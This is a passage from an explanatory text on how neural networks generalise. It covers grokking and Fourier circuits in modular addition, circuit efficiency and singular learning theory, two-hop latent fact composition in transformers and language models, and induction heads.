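The held-out pairs in these experiments come from the same finite table as the training pairs. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, each number appears in about 68 training pairs on average, so the network has many chances to place every number on its circles before it is tested. The test is in-distribution because it consists of new combinations of familiar numbers. Some held-out pairs may only reverse the order of a training pair. The network studied by He and colleagues first adds the vectors for its two inputs, so it gives the same output for (9, 20) and (20, 9), and holding out one while training on the other does not test generalisation.

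The Fourier algorithm explains why the network succeeds inside the addition table, but gives no reason to expect success outside it. A number that never appeared in training would have no learned position on the circles, and the algorithm has no step for working one out. The network also has no symbol for the modulus, 113, which is built into the weights as the spacing of the numbers around each circle. It therefore couldn't switch from 113 to 127 on request, as a person who understood the rule could.

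## Why training arrives at a mechanism that generalises

A lookup table would have fitted Nanda and colleagues' training pairs as well as the Fourier algorithm did, so something in training other than fit to the data must have favoured the algorithm.

Most proposals involve weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight then stays large only if the training error keeps pushing it away from zero.

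### Grokking as first observed

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on parts of tables for operations such as modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division mod 97. It got nearly all its training pairs right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and reached similar accuracy on the held-out pairs only after about a million steps. Its loss on held-out pairs rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. Many practitioners stop training when that loss begins to climb, and they would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

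The delay grows sharply as the training set shrinks. For permutations of five items, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in training, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly vanished, and accuracy on training and held-out pairs rose together.

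Power and colleagues tried many changes to the training procedure. Weight decay was especially effective, more than halving the data a network needed to generalise compared with most of the alternatives. But the network in the million-step run generalised without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only thing that favours general solutions.

### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

After working out the finished Fourier circuit, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training. They calculated an "excluded loss" on training pairs by removing the circuit's five frequencies from the outputs, which should do little harm to a network that relies on memory. They also calculated a "restricted loss" by keeping only those frequencies, to measure how well the circuit would do without the rest of the network.

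For the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the five frequencies were contributing little. From then until about pass 9,400, training and held-out loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was starting to depend on the Fourier circuit for pairs it had already memorised. Held-out loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of the squared weights also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup, because weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution.

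A gradual change inside the network can produce a sudden jump in accuracy because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose that, on some held-out pair, the Fourier circuit adds 4 points to the right answer while the remains of memorisation add 6 to a wrong one. The network gets the pair wrong, and still does when the scores reach 4.9 and 5.1. After a small further change, the network gets it right. If most held-out pairs switch to the right answer at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

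These measures are limited in practice because calculating them requires the final circuit's frequencies, which researchers learned by analysing the network at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit wins because it is cheaper. Their networks minimise

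error on the training pairs + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, a network can still reduce the error by becoming more confident, which takes larger scores and normally larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores from smaller weights. Training can therefore lower the total by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even when both already answer every training pair correctly.

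Memorising requires more squared weight as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new pair, whereas the general circuit handles new pairs without any change. Suppose that storing a pair takes one unit of squared weight and the general circuit takes 1,000 units however many pairs there are. Memorising then takes less squared weight than the general circuit with 300 training pairs, but more with 3,000. The amounts are less regular in real networks, but the argument implies that there is a critical training-set size at which the two need about the same squared weight.

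Efficiency explains where training ends up, but not why it takes so long to get there. To explain the delay, Varma and colleagues also assume that the general circuit is slower to learn. They tested the two assumptions together in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. The simulation reproduced grokking. Held-out loss never fell when the general table was the less efficient one, and it fell immediately when both tables learned at the same speed. They acknowledge that they have not explained why general circuits form more slowly in real networks.

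Varma and colleagues also tested the account's predictions on real networks, mainly ones trained on addition mod 113. To study memorisation by itself, they trained networks on random labels, which contain no rule to find. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the Fourier circuit did not. The size of the weights needed varied a great deal between runs, though, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some of the general ones.

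A more surprising prediction was that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the rest of the table collapsed from nearly perfect to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. Similar collapses occurred on many other tasks. The general circuit still gave the right answer for every pair left in the training set, but memorising those pairs now incurred a smaller weight-decay penalty. The account also implies that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect the final accuracy, since stronger decay raises the penalty on all weights without changing which circuit is penalised less. The accuracy curves for different strengths did overlap almost perfectly.

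The remaining prediction was looser. Near the critical size, training might produce a mixture of the two circuits, with middling accuracy, or just one of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended with partial generalisation, which they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before improving further, and they guess that many of the partial cases would also have generalised fully with more training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts semi-grokking as a confirmed prediction. That is generous, because the account only allowed for semi-grokking, and ungrokking is much better evidence for it.

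Varma and colleagues regard grokking without weight decay as the biggest gap in their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent already has a bias similar to that of weight decay, and that weight decay adds to it. This would fit the finding that grokking slows as weight decay weakens but doesn't disappear.

Other work suggests that the delay has little to do with circuits. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. As the weights grew, training loss typically fell and then stayed flat, while held-out loss fell to a minimum at some intermediate size and then rose. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data at once, but its weights can then take a long time to shrink to the size at which it generalises. Liu and colleagues used this idea to cause grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove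 it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no neurons. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose search is guided by both error and complexity. Measurements inside the network are therefore needed to show that a particular circuit has formed, because a late jump in accuracy is not enough.

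### Competition between frequencies

The efficiency account attributes memorisation and generalisation to separate circuits. In their two-layer network for addition mod 23, He and colleagues found the two less separate.

Each neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all eleven frequencies. In a trained neuron, the output wave has twice the phase of the input wave. Before training, each frequency is misaligned from that pattern by some amount, D. A frequency's growth depends on cos D, which is largest when D is zero, and a frequency also grows faster the larger it already is. Training also rotates the phases towards alignment, at a speed that depends on sin D. A small early lead in size and alignment therefore compounds until one frequency dominates the neuron. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. They proved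 it for neurons that square their inputs and start with small weights.

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the table with weight decay. At first all the frequencies in a neuron grew, at different speeds, and together they fitted the training pairs. They call the result a "perturbed Fourier solution", meaning that a memorising network already contains the waves it will later use to generalise, along with others that spoil its answers on new pairs. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies while the dominant one kept growing, and held-out loss fell sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay became the stronger force and slowly brought accuracy on held-out pairs close to 100 per cent.

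The network first memorised pairs such as (9, 20) whose mirror image, (20, 9), was also in the training set. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it memorised those afterwards. Because the network gives both orders the same answer, once it has memorised a pair it also gets the mirror image right. With this split, about three quarters of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so much of the early rise in held-out accuracy can be explained without a general rule.

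The two accounts of grokking differ on whether the weights shrink as the network starts to generalise. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, total squared weight was falling when held-out loss dropped, but in the one that He and colleagues studied, it was still rising. The two studies used different networks and trained on different shares of the table, which may explain the difference, but shrinking weights are still not a reliable sign of generalisation. In both cases, weight decay removes the parts of the network that don't contribute to the general solution.

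### From the training data to the waves

He and colleagues began their analysis by splitting the weights into frequencies, which was reasonable because earlier researchers had found waves in trained networks. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead tried to derive the waves from the training data.

The derivation starts by counting, for a fixed first number x, how often each second number occurs with each answer. In the full addition table, a second number of 0 always goes with the answer x, 1 goes with x + 1, and so on around the circle, so the counts amount to a shift by x places. When all the weights are tiny, the data affect each weight update mainly through these shifts.

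Shifting a wave changes only its phase, which is not true of most other patterns. Mathematically, waves are the eigenvectors that all shifts share. It follows, without assuming in advance that frequencies matter, that each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others early in training.

Weight decay then determines which frequencies survive. Each frequency depends on three sets of weights, for the first number, the second number and the output. In a simplified case where all three have the same size, a, and their phases are aligned, a changes at a rate proportional to a² minus a decay term. If the decay term is 0.1a, a frequency with a = 0.2 grows because 0.04 − 0.02 is positive, while one with a = 0.05 shrinks towards zero because 0.0025 − 0.005 is negative. With a larger decay term, a frequency must start larger to survive.

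Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80 per cent of the table, with random answers for a tenth of the training pairs. Changing only the weight decay produced very different results:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all learned | all learned | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | nearly all learned | nearly all learned | nearly 100% correct |
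| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | answered well |
| 0.001 | training failed | training failed | training failed |

The second row shows that a network can memorise exceptions and learn the general rule at the same time. This fits the efficiency account, because no general rule can supply the random answers, so the network has to memorise them. At the stronger setting, the drawbacks of storing them outweighed the benefit.

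The derivation applies near the start of training, with small weights and most of the table available, so it doesn't describe all of training. But it goes from the data to the mechanism, which is the direction an explanation of generalisation needs. Wang and colleagues also applied it to XOR and found the frequency it predicted.

### Singular learning theory

Weight size is one way to measure how costly a solution is. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses another, the number of nearby weight settings that work almost as well. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weight settings and gives more to those that fit the data. For a region of settings around a solution, it gives the approximation

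free energy = n × loss + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, the loss is an average per example, and λ is the local learning coefficient. A region's free energy is minus the logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant, so the learner prefers regions where it is low.

λ measures how quickly the region of weight settings with a loss within a small ε of the best shrinks as ε does. In a model with two weights, u and v, and a loss of u² + v², this region is a disc with area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc 100 times smaller. If the loss is only u², because v has no effect, the region is a strip with a width of 2√ε, and the same change makes it only 10 times smaller. The area shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. In ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many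 weights that can change together without changing the output, which makes λ smaller.

When solutions differ in accuracy, the preferred one can depend on n. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, while B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.25 and λ = 40. Using natural logarithms:

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 209 | A |
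| 1,000 | 369 | 526 | A |
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 2,868 | B |

The preference switches at about 5,100 examples. The advantage of a lower loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to log n, so enough data will justify a more complex solution.

The amount of data, n, stays fixed during grokking, so the table should not be read as a picture of grokking with n as training time. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) warn against this reading in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Both solutions also fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly equal for both and the learner favours the one with the lower λ. The theory therefore predicts which solution is favoured, but not whether or when gradient descent will reach it.

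Cullen and colleagues calculated λ exactly for two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. Under some technical assumptions, each distinct neuron adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, up to a ceiling. For p = 23, that is 34 per neuron. Below that ceiling, a solution that needs half as many distinct neurons has half the λ. They also estimated λ during training and found that it tracked the start of generalisation. They cite earlier work on small language models in which changes in λ corresponded to new linguistic abilities.

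Other measurements are less encouraging. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition mod 53, of which 168 grokked. Lakkapragada hypothesised that the change in free energy would predict how long a network took to grok. The relationship had the expected direction but was weak. A second test, on small networks for studying superposition, was inconclusive because the direction of the relationship changed with the method for detecting transitions. In a third experiment, on fitting sine waves, a large memorising network had a lower λ than a compact model that generalised. This doesn't refute the theory, which compares solutions within a single architecture, because the two networks had different architectures, but it does mean that a low λ doesn't guarantee generalisation.

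### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers combine these findings into a much broader hypothesis, that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. They use "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each depend on only a few inputs, and "synthesis" to mean a search for a program that fits the data.

The argument begins with the premise that rules govern the world, so a computer program could in principle reproduce the processes behind the data. Infinitely many programs fit any set of observations, so a learner needs a way to choose among them. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving shorter programs more weight. The total error of a learner that does this exceeds that of any computable learner by at most a constant, which depends on the computable learner's complexity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and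 even approximations take impractically long. The hypothesis is that gradient descent achieves something similar by other means.

The direct evidence comes from circuits. Besides modular addition, supporters point to the image model InceptionV1, where a dog-head detector takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and where many objects share the same edge detectors. The indirect evidence is that networks succeed at all. Approximating an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossible number of weights, but a network of reasonable size can represent any program that a reasonably small logic circuit can. Networks that can memorise random labels for photographs also generalise when trained on the real labels. A preference for simple programs would explain this, because only the real labels have a short explanation.

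Critics object that any program with numerical outputs is a function, so learning a program is a kind of curve fitting and the hypothesis that networks learn programs adds nothing. Supporters agree that learning a program is curve fitting, but reply that most curve fitting doesn't involve searching for programs. Someone who fits a polynomial, for example, has chosen a narrow family of curves in advance. A neural network can represent almost any efficient computation, and the surprising claim is that training finds compact ones among them even though nobody explicitly designed it to.

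The reply answers the charge of triviality, but the hypothesis has serious gaps, as its supporters admit. Programs are discrete while weights vary continuously, so one can move smoothly from weights that implement one program to weights that implement another, and nobody has a principled way to say at what point the weights stop implementing the first. No one can yet explain how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope of the loss, would find short programs when explicit searches for them are so slow. Researchers have also found clean, complete circuits in only a few cases.

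It is also unclear what "simple" means here. Power and colleagues found that their networks never learned x³ + xy² + y mod 97 within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table, although the rule can be written in one line of code. If training prefers short programs, they must be short in some other language, set by the network's architecture and training procedure. Unless researchers specify that language in advance, they risk calling a rule simple only because a network learned it. Circuit efficiency and λ are more modest ideas, but researchers can measure both and could show that they are wrong.

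### From small tasks to large models

Nobody has shown that the same preferences apply to large models, and Varma and colleagues give a reason for caution. Modular addition has an efficient general solution and an inefficient memorised one, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. No single circuit fits all the training data, so even the definition of efficiency becomes unclear.

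Varma and colleagues mention one suggestive case closer to language. Some attention heads continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text, which is a general method. In one set of experiments, networks without weight decay later replaced this method with answers stored in their weights, while networks with weight decay kept it. Varma and colleagues think efficiency explains the difference, but they did not test this.

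The methods that worked on modular addition are hard to apply to other networks and tasks. Nanda and colleagues could track the general circuit because there was only one and they already knew what it was. They note that their measures are specific to small networks on a single task. Even in small networks, the rule that training tends to produce can change with depth and weight decay, so a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

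A further problem is that solutions with small weights may not generalise correctly, even if training favours them in large models exactly as it does in small ones. In modular addition, the solution with small weights is also the right one. The image classifier that identifies fish by the fingers holding them has found a compact rule that works throughout the training set without memorising the photographs, and detecting fingers may well take smaller weights than detecting fish. If so, the pressure that replaces a lookup table with the Fourier algorithm would also favour detecting fingers.

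## Combining known facts in new ways

Anyone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born, even without having seen the two facts together. "When was Barack's wife born?" is often called a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps. Michelle is the linking entity, since the first fact identifies her and the second gives her birth year. A language model can make the question easier by first writing out that Barack's wife is Michelle. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine the facts internally, and models that know both facts often fail to do so.

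A correct answer from a commercial model is weak evidence that it combined facts, because a web page in its training data may state the answer. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly which combinations each network had seen.

### A world of invented facts

The invented world had 2,000 entities and 200 relations, such as "wife" or "born in". Each entity had 20 of the relations, each linking it to another random entity, which makes 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact individually, as well as two-step questions with answers, built only from a random 95 per cent of the facts. The other 2,000 facts were isolated, meaning that they appeared only on their own.

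In one run, the training data had 7.2 two-step questions for every non-isolated fact. The total was 273,600, about 38 per cent of the two-step questions those facts allow. The eight-layer network got over 99 per cent of its training data right after about 14,000 training steps. At that point, its accuracy on held-out questions built from non-isolated facts had not passed 9.2 per cent, but it approached 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions built from two isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps, although the network had learned the facts themselves.

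### Following one question through the network

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the network answers. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which token that vector would produce. In the second, interchange interventions, they copied in vectors from a question with one token changed and counted how often the answer changed.

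The network reads the example as the three tokens "Barack", "wife" and "born in". The lower layers look up the first fact at the position of "wife", where the vector encodes Michelle by layer 5. The layer 5 vector at the position of "born in" still encodes only the relation, and changing "Barack" or "wife" does not affect it. The upper layers then combine Michelle with "born in" and look up 1964.

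The first half of this circuit formed while the network was memorising. The vector at "wife" already encoded Michelle, but it had very little effect on the answer. That effect grew greatly during grokking, as the upper layers learned the second lookup.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by circuit efficiency, which they measure roughly by the number of facts a circuit must store. With the figures above, a network that memorises has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step answers. The generalising circuit needs the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and at most 38,000 copies in its upper layers. More two-step questions per fact increase the amount a memorising network must store, so the network should generalise sooner. With 18 two-step questions per fact, it answered 96.7 per cent of held-out questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities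 while keeping the ratio fixed increases both storage requirements in proportion, and it did not change the relative timing. This qualifies the idea of a critical training-set size, because the timing depended on the ratio of two-step questions to facts rather than the total number of examples.

### Why isolated facts fail in the second step

The copies in the upper layers also explain the failure. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so a fact stored in layer 3 is not available in layer 7. When the network trains on "Michelle, born in, 1964" alone, the lower layers can supply the answer, so the upper layers acquire a copy only if the fact is also the second step of some training question. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the layer-5 vectors still encoded the right linking entity and relation in questions about isolated facts, but the lookup failed after that point.

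The same study also trained networks to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger, and again kept some facts out of all the training comparisons. This time the networks handled those facts correctly. A network can look up both ages at once in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers, so it doesn't need to store any fact twice.

The explanation also implies that giving the upper layers the same weights as the lower layers should fix the problem, by supplying the facts they lack. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share weights with the last four, and the network did learn to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than familiar ones. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit diagram alone, because the prediction could have been wrong.

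Testing a model only on questions that combine two isolated facts can't reveal which step goes wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, testing each step separately. Accuracy improved late in training when only the first fact was isolated, but stayed near chance when the second was isolated, whether or not the first was familiar. Ye and colleagues had already reported this asymmetry, which is expected given the circuit, in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*

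The network can use an isolated fact in the first step only if it encodes Michelle the same way whichever fact leads to her. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 vector for a linking entity with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. In the Michelle example, this would mean replacing the vector produced by "Barack, wife" with the one produced by "Sasha, mother". Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Later the answer stayed correct, first with vectors from familiar facts and then with vectors from isolated ones. Each improvement coincided with better accuracy on the corresponding type of question.

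For single-fact questions, they also found that a linear map could reproduce almost exactly the change between layer 5 and the output. Such a map can only rescale and mix the numbers in a vector, and it fitted two-step questions much less well. The answer to a single-fact question is already present by layer 5, so training on single facts teaches the upper layers to convert an answer into output form rather than look one up.

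### Sharing layers

Zhang and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, they trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of input tokens. The training included no new two-step questions, but accuracy improved substantially on the questions the network had been failing. The second fix was a looped transformer, which passes its output through the same layers a second time. The loop raised the cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.81 between the network's internal vector for the linking entity and the vector it forms when that entity is an input token. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

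They tested the loop on two transformer designs, with invented facts and with real ones written in ordinary language:

| Looped network and data | Both facts familiar | First isolated | Second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

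The loop solves most of the problem, but the Llama-style network got only 54 per cent of the invented questions right when both facts were isolated. If the two steps failed independently, it would have got about 82 per cent right (0.99 × 0.83). Something other than the location of the facts still makes isolated facts harder to combine.

### Adding new facts after training

Results from January 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that share weights between layers and had already learned to combine facts. They continued training these models on 2,000 new facts about known entities, 8,000 old facts, and the two-step questions answerable from the old facts.

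The network could often use a new fact in the first step right away, finding the linking entity and then completing the second step. If the new fact was needed for the second step, the network found the linking entity but then failed, unless it had another long period of training or many more examples that combined new facts with other facts. The cause cannot be that later layers lack a copy of the fact, because the layers share their weights. One possible but unproven explanation is that the network learns to retrieve a new fact from the input vector for "Michelle", and its internal vector for Michelle is similar, but not close enough to retrieve the fact.

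He and colleagues also produced a network that seemed to have grokked but had not formed the circuit. They added training questions that used isolated facts in the second step, but none that used them in the first. Accuracy on held-out questions rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not reveal the linking entity in the middle layers. This network memorised new facts but could not combine them with old ones in either step, while networks with the circuit could at least use them in the first. This internal difference therefore predicted a difference in behaviour that earlier test scores had not shown. The logit lens can miss an entity that the network encodes in an unusual form, so this result doesn't prove that the network skipped the intermediate step.

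### Changing how training presents the facts

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed the training data but not the architecture. The relation "born in" is the third token in the two-step question "Barack, wife, born in", but the second in the single fact "Michelle, born in". They added a copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved "born in" to third position and "Michelle" to second, where the network also encodes her during the two-step question. They added no two-step questions about isolated facts.

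In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on questions made of two isolated facts eventually reached 100 per cent, compared with nearly zero under ordinary training. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new training data:

- With placeholder copies of the isolated facts but not of the familiar ones, the network failed to combine isolated facts.
- With copies of all the familiar facts but only some of the isolated ones, it partly succeeded.
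- With all the copies but no two-step questions, it failed on familiar and isolated facts alike.

The first of these results is a problem for the simplest version of the explanation, in which the upper layers store an isolated fact as long as it appears in the right position. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the familiar facts provide a connection, because the network sees them both in two-step questions and in the placeholder format. They measured the repaired network's accuracy but did not examine its internals. Given the network that He and colleagues found, it would be worth checking whether the repaired network looks up the linking entity.

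The remedy also worked more slowly in the original world of 2,000 entities. Accuracy on isolated facts began to rise but had not reached 100 per cent when training ended, and copying only some of the isolated facts produced no generalisation. Researchers used their understanding of the circuit to find a change in the data that works, which is more than most explanations of a network have made possible. So far, however, the change works fully only in a very small world.

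### Coverage and equivalence

An isolated fact is an extreme case of poor coverage, because it never appears in the second position during training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied coverage more generally, using functions instead of facts. They trained small transformers on some sequences of modules, which are basic functions such as sorting the letters of a string or keeping only its vowels, and tested them on other sequences. Some networks were trained only on the final output, while others were also trained on the result of each step.

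Module coverage measures how closely the use of modules in training matches their use in the test. For each position in the sequence, Pruthi and colleagues calculated

sum over modules of p(test) × ln(p(test) / p(train)),

where p is the share of sequences with that module in that position, and then averaged over positions. If sorting comes first in half the sequences in both sets and filtering in the other half, the value is 0. If sorting comes first in 90 per cent of training sequences but 10 per cent of test sequences, and filtering the reverse, it is 1.76. Accuracy fell steadily as this mismatch grew, even for networks that had trained on every step.

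Networks trained only on final outputs could fail even with good coverage. In one experiment, each module replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table, so no two sequences had the same overall effect. These networks scored 0 per cent on new sequences of every length from two to six, while networks trained on each step were nearly perfect.

Different tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the success of Wang and colleagues' network on familiar facts. Wang and colleagues used 200 relations, which form 40,000 ordered pairs, such as "wife, born in". Each pair appeared about seven times on average in the training questions, so the held-out questions mostly applied a familiar pair to a new person. Pruthi and colleagues tested sequences of functions that had not been applied to any input during training.

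The same networks did much better when a new sequence had the same effect as one from training. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the letter first and then sorting. Pruthi and colleagues first counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of inputs. Accuracy was 4 per cent when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70 per cent when all of them did. When they required a match on 95 per cent of inputs, accuracy was 84 per cent even on the split that supposedly had no equivalents, because the stricter threshold missed weaker ones. A benchmark can therefore seem to test new combinations when a network only has to reuse a function it learned in training.

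They found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of computer programs. The model improved substantially on programs whose function it had seen implemented in another way, but only slightly on programs that computed other functions. This difference remained when they replaced the functions' names with random strings. They could not control the structure of these programs as they had in the small experiments, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

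### Two-step recall in large language models

Unlike a world of random facts, ordinary text repeats some facts thousands of times, in many forms and combinations, and a large model may use several routes to the same answer. Even so, some experiments on pretrained models fit the circuit. Venuto and Venuto cite work by Biran and colleagues, who found that such models identify the linking entity in early layers and perform the second lookup in later ones. When the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, the models correctly answered up to 66 per cent of the questions they had previously failed. This makes sense if the model has the second fact but identifies the linking entity too late to look that fact up.

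In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed with one invented fact and one they already knew. In the paper's example, the invented fact, Kevin's favourite programming language, is used in the first step and the known fact in the second. The small networks also succeed in this order. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models work through the steps in order from lower to higher layers.

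More training and larger models improve the ability to combine facts, but slowly. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small transformers on questions with two, three and four steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99.1 per cent of the time when asked directly. When they had to work it out from another person born in the same year, most scored near chance, and only 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent.

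Performance also depends heavily on the type of entity that links the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts about 80 per cent of the time when the linking entity was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year. The small networks give no reason to expect this gap, since all their entities are alike.

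Newer models are better at combining facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. Gemini achieved its score with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, and scored 46 per cent without it. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, and the circuit from the small networks does not explain why the extra positions help.

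OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on this considerably. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) asked the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number, without writing out any steps. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 30 per cent. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra scored 70 per cent and Sol zero. This was an informal test of 24 prompts, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tests and also found a clear improvement on tasks that require several steps in a row.

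Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Looping let small networks use isolated facts in the second step, and Subramani suggests that it gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence. Comparing Astra with Sol cannot show which explanation is right, because the models may differ in many other ways. A better test would compare looped and ordinary models of similar size, trained on the same data.

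## Circuits found in trained language models

A network trained on modular addition or invented facts can use only what training stored in its weights, but a language model can also pick up a pattern from its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a capable model continues with "slow", although the prompt never states the task and the model's weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt consists of a few worked examples. If the prompt never occurred in training, the model has to generalise from the examples as it processes them.

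### Induction heads

The best-known circuit for in-context learning continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces a shopkeeper with the invented name Zorb Quill, where each name is a single token, and later reaches the word "Zorb" again. A model with this circuit predicts "Quill" using two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the first "Quill", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Zorb".
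2. At the second "Zorb", a head in a later layer looks for positions whose record matches the current token. The first "Quill" matches, so it receives most of the attention.
3. The later head copies the identity of the token it found, which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

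Both heads can work on "Zorb Quill" even if the name never appeared in training. The circuit stores only a way to compare tokens and a way to copy them, and it applies both to any pair, whereas a table of word pairs would need an entry for the name. The circuit does need a usable vector for each token. If a token never appeared in training, its vector would be close to its random starting value, and the heads might not match or copy it correctly.

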